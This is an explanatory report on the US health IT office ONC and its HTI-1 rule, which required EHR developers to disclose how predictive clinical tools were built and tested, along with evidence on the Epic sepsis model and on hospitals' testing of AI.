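# The US health IT office (ONC) and its HTI-1 rule on algorithm transparency

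## How a software certification office came to regulate algorithms (2004 to April 2023)

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health IT (ONC) is part of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). It was called ASTP/ONC from 2024 to 2026. ONC writes the criteria for certifying electronic health record software, which hospitals and doctors' practices use to keep notes, test results and prescriptions. In December 2023 it issued a rule, HTI-1, that required makers of certified software to show users how the predictive tools supplied with it had been built, tested and maintained. These tools apply relationships learned from past patients' data to a new patient, for instance to estimate the risk of a dangerous infection. A later rule, HTI-5, published on 28 October 2026, repeals those requirements effective 28 December 2026.

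### The office and its powers

The office began as a single post. *Executive Order 13335* (Bush, 2004) directed the Secretary of HHS to establish a National Health Information Technology Coordinator to lead the development of "interoperable" health IT, meaning systems that can read one another's records. HHS said the aim was widespread adoption of interoperable records within ten years. On 6 May 2004 the Secretary, Tommy Thompson, appointed David Brailer to the post. Brailer had to give the government a report on a strategic plan within 90 days, but he had no authority to make rules for software companies.

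Congress supplied that authority in two steps. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2023), the proposal that later became HTI-1, cites both as its legal basis. The first was the HITECH Act of February 2009, part of that year's economic stimulus law. It required the coordinator to keep or recognise a programme for the voluntary certification of health IT, and allowed the Secretary to adopt the standards and criteria for it. It also defines a "qualified electronic health record" as one with the capacity to "provide clinical decision support". Decision support then meant mostly alerts and reminders, but the phrase gave ONC a reason to set requirements for any software that advises clinicians from inside the record. ONC has had a criterion for decision support since 2010.

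The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 extended the programme from products to their developers. To keep its certificates, a developer must now meet continuing conditions. It may not engage in "information blocking" (obstructing the legitimate exchange of health data) or stop customers from discussing how its software performs. It must also test its products in real settings and attest twice a year to its own compliance.

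### How certification works, and why developers seek it

ONC publishes certification criteria and approved testing methods, but other organisations do the testing and certification. Each criterion is a numbered requirement for a given function. According to ONC's *Health IT Certification Program Overview* (2024), a developer first takes its product to a testing laboratory that ONC has authorised and that a programme of the National Institute of Standards and Technology has accredited. If the product passes, a separate private organisation, called an ONC-Authorized Certification Body, certifies it and adds it to a public list. A product can be a full record system or a single module.

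The certification bodies keep checking products after certifying them, partly at random and partly in response to complaints, although ONC cautions that they have not checked every product. A developer whose software falls short must agree on a plan to correct it. If the fault remains, the certification body can suspend or withdraw the certificate. A developer that loses a certificate for failing a criterion cannot certify any of its products until it shows that it has corrected the problem. A 2016 rule also lets ONC review a product directly, for example when it reasonably believes that the software may pose a serious risk to public health or safety.

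Certification is voluntary. Companies may sell uncertified record software, and hospitals may buy it. But Medicare, the federal insurance scheme for older and disabled people, gives hospitals and clinicians a strong financial reason to use certified software. Under the HITECH Act, Medicare and Medicaid paid them for the "meaningful use" of certified records. The successor schemes, the Promoting Interoperability Program for hospitals and a part of the Merit-based Incentive Payment System for clinicians, still require certified software, and poor results in them reduce Medicare payments. Few hospitals can ignore those reductions, so most developers need to have their software certified.

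The duties fall on the developer. A criterion may require a company to build a screen that explains an alert, but it does not require a doctor to open the screen or a hospital to switch off the alert if the explanation is poor. A hospital that writes and certifies its own record software counts as a developer, but most hospitals buy theirs. ONC could therefore change what information reached the people who choose and use predictive tools, but it had no comparable power over what they did with it.

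### Decision support before 2023

The first criterion for clinical decision support, adopted in 2010, covered rules written by people. Certified software had to check for drug interactions and allergies, run other rules based on a clinic's specialty or priorities, raise alerts in real time, and count how many alerts users responded to. In 2012 ONC added that the software should display the source or citation behind an intervention, fit the intervention to the patient's circumstances, and present it at a useful moment to someone who could act on it.

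The version adopted in 2015, still in force in 2023, required developers to give users four "source attributes", or items of background information, for each intervention: a bibliographic citation, the developer, the funding source, and the release or revision date. This list is reasonable for an alert that applies a published guideline, since a doubtful clinician can read the guideline. It is much less useful for a model fitted to hundreds of thousands of patient records, because such a model is not based on a guideline, and the four items leave out which patients' records were used, what exactly the model predicts and how often it is right.

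By 2023 models of this kind were common. ONC observed that certified record software supplied the data on which developers trained the models, fed them live data in use, and displayed their output to clinicians. Record companies made some of the models. Others came from third parties or from hospitals, which built and ran them through the record company's product.

### Three studies of predictive tools

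The best-known problem involved sepsis, a severe response to infection in which organs begin to fail. Epic Systems, which supplied records software to 56 percent of US hospitals and health systems, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on their own hospital's records. The test covered 38,455 stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019, and the model calculated a score every 15 minutes. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays.

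They measured accuracy by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who has the condition than to one who does not. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The Michigan team found an AUROC of 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 reported in Epic's information sheet. At the alert threshold they examined, the model flagged 6,971 stays, 18 percent of the total, but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or two in three. It caught the other 843, so about 12 percent of the flagged stays involved sepsis. All but 183 of the patients it caught received timely antibiotics anyway.

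The gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures came largely from different definitions of sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently, and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. A model built that way learns in part to predict what doctors have already noticed. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and discarded scores from after a clinician had acted. Singh objected that Epic's definition was imprecise and not clinically meaningful, but did not accuse Epic of getting its own analysis wrong. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the study.

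Later studies have mostly supported this finding, which came from a single hospital system. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three validations of the sepsis model, covering 922,754 patients, and found an AUROC of 0.65. Epic released a redesigned version in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions at four health systems and found AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version and 0.65 to 0.84 for the old. But with the threshold set to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, only 13 to 26 percent of the patients the new version flagged had sepsis. More than 100 organisations were still using the original version in August 2025.

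Two years before the Michigan study, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues had reported a different kind of failure in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). They examined one of the commercial algorithms that health systems use to select patients with complex needs for extra help. It affected millions of people. Among patients with the same risk score, they found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. The algorithm predicted the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. But less money is spent on Black patients than on White patients because of unequal access to care, so equal predicted cost did not mean equal need. Correcting the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

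Cost looked like an effective proxy for health by some measures of predictive accuracy, so a buyer who asked only about the algorithm's accuracy could have been satisfied with the answer. It would have been more useful to ask what the algorithm had been trained to predict.

In *Assessment of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines by Commonly Used Clinical Prediction Models*, Lu, Callahan and colleagues (2022) examined how much a buyer could learn from Epic's "model briefs", documents for users that they likened to the leaflet in a box of medicine. They combined 15 published guidelines on how to report a predictive model into a list of 220 distinct items. Four reviewers read the March 2021 briefs for Epic's 12 most widely adopted models and marked each applicable item as reported or not. A fifth person settled disagreements.

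The median brief reported 39 percent of the items that applied to it, and the range was narrow, from 31 to 47 percent. What the briefs covered and what they left out followed a pattern:

| Item | Briefs reporting it, of 12 |
|---|---|
| Outcome that the model predicts | 12 |
| How clinicians should use the model | 12 |
| AUROC | 12 |
| External validation (a test on data from elsewhere) | 4 |
| Performance broken down by subgroup of patients | 4 |
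| Amount of missing data | 1 |
| Confidence intervals or other measure of uncertainty | 0 |
| Calibration plot (whether predicted risks match actual rates) | 0 |

The 39 percent figure should be read with caution because it treats every item as equally important, which Lu and colleagues warned against, and comes from one vendor. The scoring also favoured Epic, because reviewers gave credit when in doubt. For example, a brief advising customers to contact a support representative about validation was counted as describing how to test the model in a new setting. The details in the table are more useful than the overall figure. Most of the briefs lacked outside tests and results by subgroup, which a hospital would want if it worried about another sepsis model or another biased score.

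The audit also offers mixed evidence on whether disclosure works as a remedy. Each of the 12 briefs, including the one for the sepsis model, already stated the outcome its model predicted, so a written definition had not been enough to warn hospitals off the sepsis model. But after Epic's data scientists read a preprint of the study, they added confidence intervals and an account of how they handled missing data. The documents improved without any rule, though only after a research team had scrutinized them.

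### The April 2023 proposal

ONC published its proposal on 18 April 2023. It would replace the old criterion with one for "decision support interventions" (DSIs), meaning any function in the software that helps a user make a decision. Within that category, it would define a class of predictive DSIs, for which certified software would have to let users review additional source attributes, including some chosen for their relevance to health equity. The software would also have to show users whether a DSI used demographic data or data about patients' social circumstances.

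Developers would have to apply "intervention risk management" practices to the predictive tools and post a summary of those practices at a public web address. Their software would have to accept user feedback on the interventions and make it available for export in a computer-readable format. These duties would cover every predictive DSI that a certified product would "enable or interface with", including models the developer had not made.

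The proposal did not set a minimum accuracy or require ONC to approve a model before a hospital used it. ONC argued that transparency would let health care providers and other users scrutinise the tools themselves, and that the resulting trust would encourage wider use of predictive tools that were "fair, appropriate, valid, effective, and safe". It expected the published information to inform discussion in industry and universities about how to evaluate such tools and report their performance. Together, 15 guidelines contained 220 different requests, which suggests that there was not yet the agreed test that an approval scheme would have needed.

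ONC's legal authority also suited a disclosure rule. ONC tied the proposal to its statutory task of providing information to guide medical decisions "at the time and place of care", and the HITECH Act also charges it with promoting competition and consumer choice, which better-informed buyers would support. Its certification powers concern record software. Judging clinical products one at a time is closer to the work of the Food and Drug Administration, which reviews some medical software as devices. The weakness of disclosure was that it depended on readers. Lu and colleagues thought the full set of 220 items would be burdensome for developers to report and overwhelming for an end user, so the rule's success would depend partly on how well ONC chose the items to require.

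ONC presented the plan as part of a bipartisan effort. It cited a memorandum and an executive order on trustworthy AI from the last months of the first Trump administration, along with President Biden's orders on racial equity and the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. It also relied on a 2019 National Academy of Medicine report that called for systematic reporting on the data, algorithms and performance of health care AI.

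Besides the algorithm provisions, the proposed rule covered data standards, public health reporting and information blocking. ONC estimated that the whole rule would cost $742 million in the first year, almost all of it to developers, and bring benefits averaging $1.0 billion a year. It invited comments until 20 June 2023 and proposed that developers comply with the new decision support criterion by 31 December 2024.

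## What the HTI-1 rule required of predictive tools (December 2023)

ONC completed the HTI-1 rule in December 2023, and it took effect on 8 February 2024. Like the April proposal, the rule relied on disclosure, but it covered far fewer tools. The requirements for these tools form one certification criterion, 45 CFR 170.315(b)(11), which replaced the older criterion for clinical decision support.

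*Decision support interventions* (2024), ONC's companion guide to the criterion, gives the criterion's text in six parts. Part (i) requires decision support to appear while someone is using the software. Part (ii) lets hospitals configure it by the user's role and lets users send feedback on some of it. Part (iii) requires that selected staff be able to switch on both evidence-based and predictive DSIs. Much of parts (i) to (iii) came from the older criterion. The main new duties are in parts (iv) to (vi), which cover the source attributes, the ability to read and edit them, and risk management.

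### What counted as a predictive DSI

ONC defined a predictive DSI as a tool that supports decision-making using algorithms or models that "derive relationships from training data" and that produces a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis. A tool had to meet every part of the definition. In practice, most tools counted as predictive if their developers had fitted them to data, and as evidence-based if experts had written their rules, however complicated.

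A tool did not have to use a sophisticated method to count as a predictive DSI. ONC considered LACE+, which estimates a discharged patient's risk of early death or urgent readmission from facts such as length of stay and recent emergency visits, a likely predictive DSI. It put other scores built by logistic regression, a long-established statistical method for estimating a probability from several variables, in the same category. A machine-learning alert for sepsis also qualified. The SOFA index, which grades organ failure, did not, because a panel of experts had set its scoring. Clinicians could therefore have very different information available about two similar-looking scores on the same screen.

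ONC limited evidence-based decision support interventions (DSIs) to those that software actively presents to users during clinical work, that relate to a patient's care, and that do not meet the definition of a predictive DSI. A reminder to book a follow-up appointment within 12 weeks, as a national task force recommends, fell into this category.

The definition covered large language models that supported decisions. ONC gave the example of a model that drafts clinical notes, which helps a clinician decide what to document. A model that recommends a treatment fits the definition more clearly. ONC's examples did not include a model that summarises a patient's record, but the same reasoning would cover one if clinicians relied on the summary to make decisions. Software that only makes a scanned page searchable was outside the definition because it supports no decision.

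The definition also left out models that only group similar records, without a known outcome to learn from. ONC reasoned that nobody could readily assess the accuracy or fairness of such a model, because there is no right answer to compare its output with. Language models, by contrast, learn largely by predicting the next word in existing text, so the right answer is already in the text.

A tool could qualify as a predictive DSI regardless of its level of risk, who built it, whether its purpose was clinical or administrative, or whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulated it as a medical device. A model for scheduling appointments could qualify, as could one for detecting tumours in images.

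### Whose tools the developer had to document

The definition was broad, but a health record developer had to disclose information only about tools it supplied "as part of its Health IT Module", meaning its certified product. ONC explained that a developer supplies a tool when it takes on "stewardship and accountability" for the tool and explicitly offers it to customers. This covered models made by the developer or its subsidiaries, as well as outside models that the developer included in its product, such as the published LACE+ score or another company's language model.

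The rule's disclosure requirement did not cover a model that a hospital had built for itself or bought directly from another company, even if the model drew its data from the certified health record software and displayed its results there. The software's developer only had to provide a way to switch such a model on and a set of fields for describing it. The developer did not have to fill in those fields, and neither did the hospital or the other company.

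The April 2023 proposal would have covered those models too. It would have required developers to attest "yes" or "no" to whether their product enabled or interfaced with any predictive DSI. Developers objected that they could not know what every customer had connected, and that a truthful "no" could become false as soon as one hospital installed an outside model. ONC agreed and dropped the attestation.

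The change made the requirement workable because developers know what they sell. But a hospital that got a sepsis model through its electronic health record vendor could receive full documentation, while another that bought the same model directly could receive none.

### The source attributes

In a guide for developers, ONC (2024) counted 31 source attributes for predictive DSIs. The rule groups them into nine categories:

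| Category | What the developer had to describe | Items | Items it could leave blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details and output | Developer and contact details, funding source, what the output is and what type | 4 | 0 |
| Purpose | Intended use, patients, users and role in the decision | 4 | 0 |
| Cautions | Uses to avoid; known risks and limitations | 2 | 0 |
| Development and inputs | Who was in the training data and who was left out, use of demographic and social data, how representative the data were, relevance to the intended setting | 4 | 0 |
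| Fairness in development | Approach to fair output; steps to manage or reduce bias | 2 | 0 |
| External validation | Where the outside test took place, who ran it, on which patients and how | 4 | 4 |
| Measured performance | Validity and fairness on data from the original source and from other sources; studies of effects on patients | 5 | 3 |
| Ongoing maintenance | How and how often the developer monitors validity and fairness; local results for each | 4 | 2 |
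| Updates | How and how often the developer updates the model and corrects its performance | 2 | 2 |

For the tools it supplied, a developer had to complete 20 items and could leave 11 blank, provided that the software showed the information was unavailable. The two optional items under maintenance were the local results, and the three under performance were validity on outside data, fairness on outside data, and studies of effects on patients. These results are the most likely to contradict a developer's own figures. An outside test, for example, exposed the weakness of Epic's sepsis model.

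ONC also allowed some leeway in the other 20. A developer could state that information was unavailable and impossible to recreate, for instance if it had taken a model from a published paper and had no access to the training data. For a language model that used only free text, the developer could state that the training data did not include variables such as race and language. That would be accurate about structured fields, but clinical notes often mention such details in passing.

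ONC had reviewed 17 sets of published recommendations for reporting on models. It favoured items that appeared often, that users could interpret, that helped to identify bias, or that indicated whether a model would work outside the place where it was developed. The resulting list was much shorter than the 220 items that Lu and colleagues had compiled, and it addressed two gaps they had found in Epic's briefs, in outside testing and in performance across groups of patients. It would also have helped a buyer of the algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, who would have learned from an accurate description of the output that it predicted the cost of care.

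Evidence-based decision support interventions (DSIs) had only 13 attributes, none of which concerned accuracy. Four came from the 2015 criterion. The other nine identified any use of race, ethnicity, language, sexual orientation, gender identity, sex, date of birth, social circumstances or health status assessments. The developer had to name the data the intervention used but did not have to explain how it used them.

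### Information without a pass mark

Like the proposal, HTI-1 set no minimum performance for a predictive DSI, and ONC approved no model under it. A developer could supply a poor model and still comply if it described the model properly. ONC wanted users to judge whether a tool was "fair, appropriate, valid, effective, and safe" (FAVES). It considered specific measures or thresholds premature because researchers and industry groups had not agreed on how to evaluate these qualities.

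To see what such a judgement involves, suppose an alert has a sensitivity of 80 percent (it flags 80 percent of patients who have a condition) and a specificity of 90 percent (it leaves 90 percent of patients without the condition unflagged). Two hospitals install it. The condition affects 10 percent of patients at the first and 2 percent at the second.

| Per 1,000 patients | First hospital | Second hospital |
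|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 100 | 20 |
| Correct alerts | 80 | 16 |
| False alerts | 90 | 98 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 47 percent | 14 percent |

The share of alerts that are correct is (sensitivity × prevalence) / [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]. The model has the same sensitivity and specificity at both hospitals, but about six in seven alerts at the second would be false.

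Three attributes might have shown the second hospital that the developer had built the alert for sicker patients: the intended patient population, the criteria for including patients in the training data, and the relevance of those data to the intended setting. Results from an outside hospital with similar patients would have been more direct evidence, and local results would have settled the question, but the developer could leave both blank if it had no such results. The hospital could also do the calculation itself if it knew its own prevalence and the model's sensitivity and specificity at the alert threshold.

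The rule required information on validity but did not name a measure, so a hospital might not get those two figures. A developer could report only an AUROC, which does not account for how common the condition is. A hospital with a good analyst would know to ask the developer for more.

### Reading, editing and commenting

The software had to give "a limited set of identified users" access to plain-language descriptions of the attributes. Each hospital could decide who those users were, and ONC said they might be the staff who choose and install tools, so doctors responding to an alert might have no access. ONC had proposed making the information available by direct display or through a link, but dropped this after commenters warned of cluttered screens. The final rule prescribed no format and did not require anyone to read the information.

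The selected users could also edit the entries and add their own attributes. ONC described a hospital that retests a model after three months of use and replaces the earlier local result with its own. Hospitals could use the same fields to document models they had built or bought elsewhere. The record developer was not responsible for the accuracy of what its customers entered.

The final rule narrowed the proposed feedback requirement to evidence-based DSIs. Users had to be able to comment on these tools electronically, and the hospital had to be able to export the comments in a computable format with the action taken, user, date and location. ONC agreed with commenters on the proposal that this suited evidence-based tools best, and left predictive DSIs out. The rule therefore required a way for a nurse to record an objection to a guideline reminder but not to a sepsis model, whose errors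 are harder to anticipate.

### Risk management, updating and deadlines

Part (vi) of the criterion required developers to analyse each predictive DSI they supplied for risks to validity, reliability, robustness, fairness, intelligibility, safety, security and privacy. They also had to take steps to reduce those risks, and to maintain policies and controls on how they managed the tool, including how they acquired and used data. ONC suggested the National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI risk framework as a guide but did not require it. Developers could apply more rigour to some tools than to others.

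Each developer also had to post a summary of these practices at a web address that anyone could open without preconditions. The certification body had to review the summary before issuing a certificate, and had to link to it from the public list of certified products. The rule made only this part of the disclosure public, since the source attributes went to the selected users at each hospital. The summary did not have to include code or explain how the developer had tuned a model, and ONC let developers decide how detailed to make it.

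Compliance checks were light. *Decision support interventions* states that a developer could satisfy the criterion by attesting to its certification body that it conformed. ONC provided no test procedure, although developers had to submit plans for testing their products in real use, and the results.

ONC also required developers to keep reviewing the attributes, the risk practices and the public summary, and to update them as necessary. A developer that obtained new results for an item it had left blank had to add them. ONC's example was a fairness test on outside data after a customer had begun using the tool. By the same logic, a developer that knew of an outside study like the one at Michigan could not have kept reporting that no such evidence was available.

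The main deadline was 31 December 2024, by which developers had to update their software, provide it to customers and publish their risk summaries to keep their products within ONC's definition of a basic electronic health record. The old criterion expired on 1 January 2025, when the updating duty began. From 1 January 2026 developers also had to use a later version of ONC's standard list of health data, which added to the data that evidence-based DSIs had to identify. ONC had extended the deadlines for nearly every other standard and criterion in the proposal, but kept the original date for decision support because the technology was changing quickly.

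### Objections and ONC's replies

Most commenters supported the proposal's aims, but many disputed the details. Software companies, insurers and trade associations said that the attributes would expose trade secrets, such as how they had chosen a model's inputs and tuned its settings. ONC replied that medical journals already expected much of the same information from researchers, and that the rule did not require model parameters or detailed definitions of variables. It also required developers to disclose inputs only if they were among the nine kinds of demographic, social and health assessment data. It did not adopt a suggestion to let developers redact whatever they considered proprietary, and argued that the public benefit outweighed any remaining concern.

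These limits protected developers but left readers with less information. Epic's figures for its sepsis model had differed from Michigan's largely because the two defined sepsis differently. Under HTI-1, a developer had to say that its model predicted sepsis, but it did not have to explain in detail how it had identified sepsis in the training data or disclose that the model used, for example, an antibiotic order as an input.

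A related worry was that large health record companies would see information belonging to small competitors whose tools ran on their systems. ONC answered that a small company could give its tool's attributes directly to the hospital, and that health record companies could build the fields so that they had no access to the entries.

Some commenters expected a heavy burden for an uncertain benefit, and one argued that the rule might widen health disparities by slowing innovation. ONC pointed out that developers who supplied no predictive DSIs, many of them smaller companies, could meet the criterion with limited extra work. That was a fair answer for those companies, but less so for large developers, which had to write and maintain a set of attributes for every model they supplied.

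Many commenters thought the definition was too broad and wanted it limited to clinical or high-risk tools. ONC refused, citing research on racial bias in appointment scheduling as evidence that administrative models can harm patients. It also said that sorting tools by risk would be complex because some affect millions of people indirectly. Other commenters feared that the rule would apply to companies making general-purpose language models. ONC replied that a record developer that included such a model in its product was responsible for complying, and that useful information about language models was available even if the models were hard to explain.

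Device makers and others asked ONC to exempt software that the FDA already regulated. ONC replied that the two agencies had separate powers and purposes, and that it had consulted the FDA on the definition. It said that a company with an FDA-authorised tool would already have much of the information and could use it to satisfy both agencies. ONC also argued that users would benefit from having the same kinds of information about every tool, whether or not it was a device.

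Some commenters questioned whether ONC had the authority to regulate these tools, particularly software not submitted for certification. ONC relied on the HITECH Act's reference to clinical decision support, which places no specific limits on the technology. Restricting the duty to tools that certified developers supplied also greatly weakened the objection about uncertified software.

Other critics thought the rule too weak because it did not ensure that developers had validated their tools for all groups of patients. ONC responded that users would be able to check, before relying on a model, whether its developer had tested it adequately for validity and fairness. It acknowledged that the rule did not require users to check, but noted that some might already have duties under nondiscrimination law.

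## The requirements in practice, 2024 and 2025

While software developers prepared for the 31 December 2024 deadline, HHS gave ONC a larger role in the department's own AI policy. In July 2024 HHS moved technology and data policy from its Assistant Secretary for Administration to ONC, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2024). The head of ONC also became Assistant Secretary for Technology Policy, and the office became ASTP/ONC, a change that HHS reversed in 2026.

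ONC gained three senior posts with duties across HHS: a chief technology officer, a chief AI officer and a chief data officer. The chief technology officer's office, which included the other two posts, was to lead the department's digital strategy and data policy and advise on ethical, legal and social questions about new technologies. According to Healthcare Dive's *HHS reorganizes technology functions, renames ONC*, the chief AI officer would set HHS's AI strategy, coordinate its approach to AI in health care and govern its internal use of AI. Micky Tripathi, who had led ONC since 2021, headed the renamed ONC and was acting chief AI officer while HHS looked for a permanent one.

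For a time, the same official oversaw HTI-1 and coordinated AI policy in a department that includes the FDA and the agency that runs Medicare. But ONC's certification powers come from Congress, so an internal reorganisation could not extend them, and hospitals and makers of uncertified software had no new obligations.

### The January 2025 strategic plan

Ten days before President Biden left office, HHS released its *Strategic Plan for the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health* (2025), which created no legal obligations. The chief AI officer was to drive the plan's implementation, and ONC was to coordinate AI policy and adoption across the department. Fierce Healthcare's *HHS' new AI strategic plan promises increased guidance and funding* reported that, in care delivery, HHS intended to offer technical assistance, train health care providers and clarify how existing regulation applied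 to AI.

On transparency, HHS proposed to build on HTI-1 and the National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI risk framework. It described HTI-1 as a way to map risks by making available the information people need to assess a tool's benefits and dangers. It also committed to promoting outside evaluation, monitoring and "transparency reporting".

The plan defined the five FAVES qualities, and two of the definitions required more evidence than HTI-1 did. To count as valid, a model had to be proven accurate on both internal and external data. To count as effective, it had to have shown benefits in real-world conditions. HTI-1 let developers leave blank their results on external data and any studies of effects on patients. A hospital could therefore receive every attribute the rule required and still lack the evidence to call a tool valid or effective under HHS's definitions.

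### What developers published

The public summaries of risk management are the part of developers' compliance that outsiders can read. Epic's summary matters most because of the company's market share and the history of its sepsis model. The summary, *Predictive DSI* (2025), is a few pages long. It is dated 26 March 2025 but describes the company's practices as of October 2024.

Epic says it examines some tools more closely than others, depending on factors such as their complexity, their use of sensitive demographic data and the decisions they inform. Clinical experts from Epic and its customers validate clinical tools. Expert reviewers check the risk analysis before Epic approves a release. Epic then evaluates its own models every three or six months to decide which to improve or retire. If it investigates a safety concern and finds something significant, it informs every organisation that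 uses the tool.

Hospitals are responsible for much of the testing. Epic supplies software that lets a hospital measure a model's performance on its own patients, compare results between demographic groups and watch for changes in the incoming data. The first check resembles the Michigan team's test of the sepsis model. These checks help only if the hospital has staff to run them and interpret the results.

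In the document, Epic names no models, not even the sepsis model it sells, and gives no performance figures. It also does not state how many predictive DSIs it supplies, what test result would stop a release, or whether it has ever retired a model after a review. Some of its commitments are loose. It lists processes it "may use" for high-risk clinical models, and says project teams carry out extra bias analysis "as needed". None of this broke the rule, because the only thing Epic had to make public was a summary of its practices.

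Other developers took a similar approach. Oracle Health (2024) says that "impartial" health and data science experts must review every AI feature for customers before release. The team that built the feature has to submit an assessment of its data, an evaluation of the model and a plan for monitoring it. Oracle, too, names no model and publishes no results. But a smaller company, MIE, identifies its AI product, Ozwell, in *Intervention Risk Management for Predictive Decision Support Interventions with AI*.

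eClinicalWorks' *Summary of Intervention Risk Management Practices* (2024) is more specific about procedure. The company tries out each predictive DSI with selected health care providers before general release. Licensed clinicians review any tool that could affect a medical decision, and staff keep a log of hazards, their causes and the controls for each. To limit bias, eClinicalWorks withholds demographic data that a tool does not need. It tests whether outputs differ between demographic groups only "when necessary" and in proportion to the risk. Withholding demographic data would not have fixed the algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, since its bias came from predicting cost in place of illness.

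### Where users found the attributes

Developers put the source attributes inside their software, and some opened them to more users than HTI-1 required. Oracle calls its version a "Health Model Card" and says the record system's end users can access it. According to Oracle Health's *View a Decision Support Intervention Summary*, when a notification has supporting information, the user can select "Open DSI Model Card" to open a dialog box, so a clinician who doubts an alert can look up its background without leaving the record. eClinicalWorks also makes the attributes available for review in its software, and Epic provides documentation within its system.

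Organisations outside the health record industry offered templates for the required disclosures. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation (DIHI) had written a one-page label, "Model Facts", for its own sepsis model, Sepsis Watch, and ONC cited the label several times in HTI-1. DIHI's *‘Model Facts’ v2 label for HTI-1 compliance* introduces a version revised to fit the rule's 31 attributes. Anyone may adapt it for free, even for commercial use. The Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, also has a model card. HTI-1 prescribed no format, so developers could use one of these templates or write their own. Hospitals could also ask for a completed card when they bought a model directly from a company other than their health record vendor.

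### Checking and enforcement

Developers decided for themselves which of their tools were predictive DSIs. ONC gave examples in its compliance guide but said it did not assess whether specific algorithms met the definition. eClinicalWorks notes in its summary that not all of its AI features qualify, but it does not list those that do. Without such a list, an outsider cannot check whether a developer has classified its tools correctly.

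Once a developer had attested that it met the requirements, a complaint about a missing or misleading attribute would probably have to come from someone at a hospital who could view the attributes. Even then, the certification body could more easily tell that a field was empty than that a reported accuracy figure was wrong.

A law firm's account of the HTI-5 proposal, republished by Mondaq, states that ONC declined to use its direct review powers against developers whose only failing was missing HTI-1's later deadline of 1 January 2026. That deadline applied to ONC's updated list of health data, so the decision did not release developers from their main duties for predictive DSIs.

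ONC had already stopped requiring certified products to support data fields for sexual orientation and gender identity, after President Trump's Executive Order 14168 directed federal agencies to recognise only two sexes. HTI-1 had required developers to identify the use of both kinds of data, among others, in evidence-based DSIs.

### How hospitals used and tested predictive tools

Most national figures on hospitals' use of predictive tools come from a survey that the American Hospital Association runs with ONC funding. The association invites every US hospital to respond, and the chief information officer usually answers. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) explains that respondents state what proportion of their predictive AI they have evaluated on data from their own hospital or health system. The answers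 show whether a hospital reports testing its models, but not how well it tested them or what it found.

In a January 2025 *Health Affairs* study, Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and colleagues analysed the 2023 survey. About 65 percent of hospitals, or 1,696, used predictive models integrated with their record system, MedTech Dive reported. Of those, 61 percent had evaluated the models on their own data for accuracy and 44 percent for bias. Hospitals that predicted inpatients' risks were more likely to report local testing than those that used models for outpatient follow-up or billing. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* quotes the researchers' suggestion that hospitals might wrongly regard administrative tools as less risky. ONC had made a similar argument when it refused to limit HTI-1 to clinical tools.

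ONC's own analysts then compared two years of the survey. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, used answers from 2,547 hospitals in 2023 and 2,253 in 2024, with response rates of 58 and 51 percent. They weighted the results to allow for hospitals that did not reply. The share using predictive AI rose from 66 to 71 percent. Among the users, the amount of testing changed as follows:

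| Hospitals using predictive AI that reported | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing any models for accuracy | 80 percent | 82 percent |
| Testing all or most models for accuracy | 63 percent | 71 percent |
| Testing any models for bias | 73 percent | 74 percent |
| Testing all or most models for bias | 44 percent | 57 percent |
| Monitoring or evaluating any models after installation | Not asked | 79 percent |

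Nong's figures look much lower than the 80 and 73 percent in the table for the same year, but they are close to the figures for hospitals that tested all or most of their models. The gap probably comes from how the two analyses counted, not from a large rise in testing between the two publications. In the 2024 survey, 15 percent of respondents did not know whether their hospital had tested for accuracy, and 21 percent did not know whether it had tested for bias.

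Two-thirds of the hospitals using predictive AI in 2024 had a committee or task force responsible for evaluating it, and three-quarters gave the job to more than one group. These groups were the natural readers of source attributes, but Chang and colleagues did not report whether they had used any information from developers.

Hospitals' resources made a large difference to their use of predictive AI. In 2024, 86 percent of hospitals in multi-hospital systems used it, compared with 37 percent of independent hospitals. The rate was 90 percent among customers of the largest health record company and 50 percent among other hospitals. Hospitals with more money and technical expertise were also more likely to test what they used, according to the University of Minnesota. Nong warned that poorer hospitals were buying products "off the shelf" that might not suit their patients. These hospitals had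 the most to gain from a developer's description of its model because they had little evidence of their own, but they were also less likely to have an analyst who could spot what the description left out.

The disclosure duty did not cover models that hospitals had built or bought separately, and the surveys show that these were common. In 2024, 80 percent of hospitals with predictive AI used models from their record developer, but 52 percent used models from other companies and 50 percent used models they had built themselves.

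Generative AI widened this gap. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) used a survey of 2,203 hospitals, conducted between April and October 2025. It found that 69 percent used predictive AI and 77 percent used generative AI, most often to draft notes from recordings of consultations. Of the hospitals with generative AI, 85 percent used third-party tools and 61 percent used tools from their record developer.

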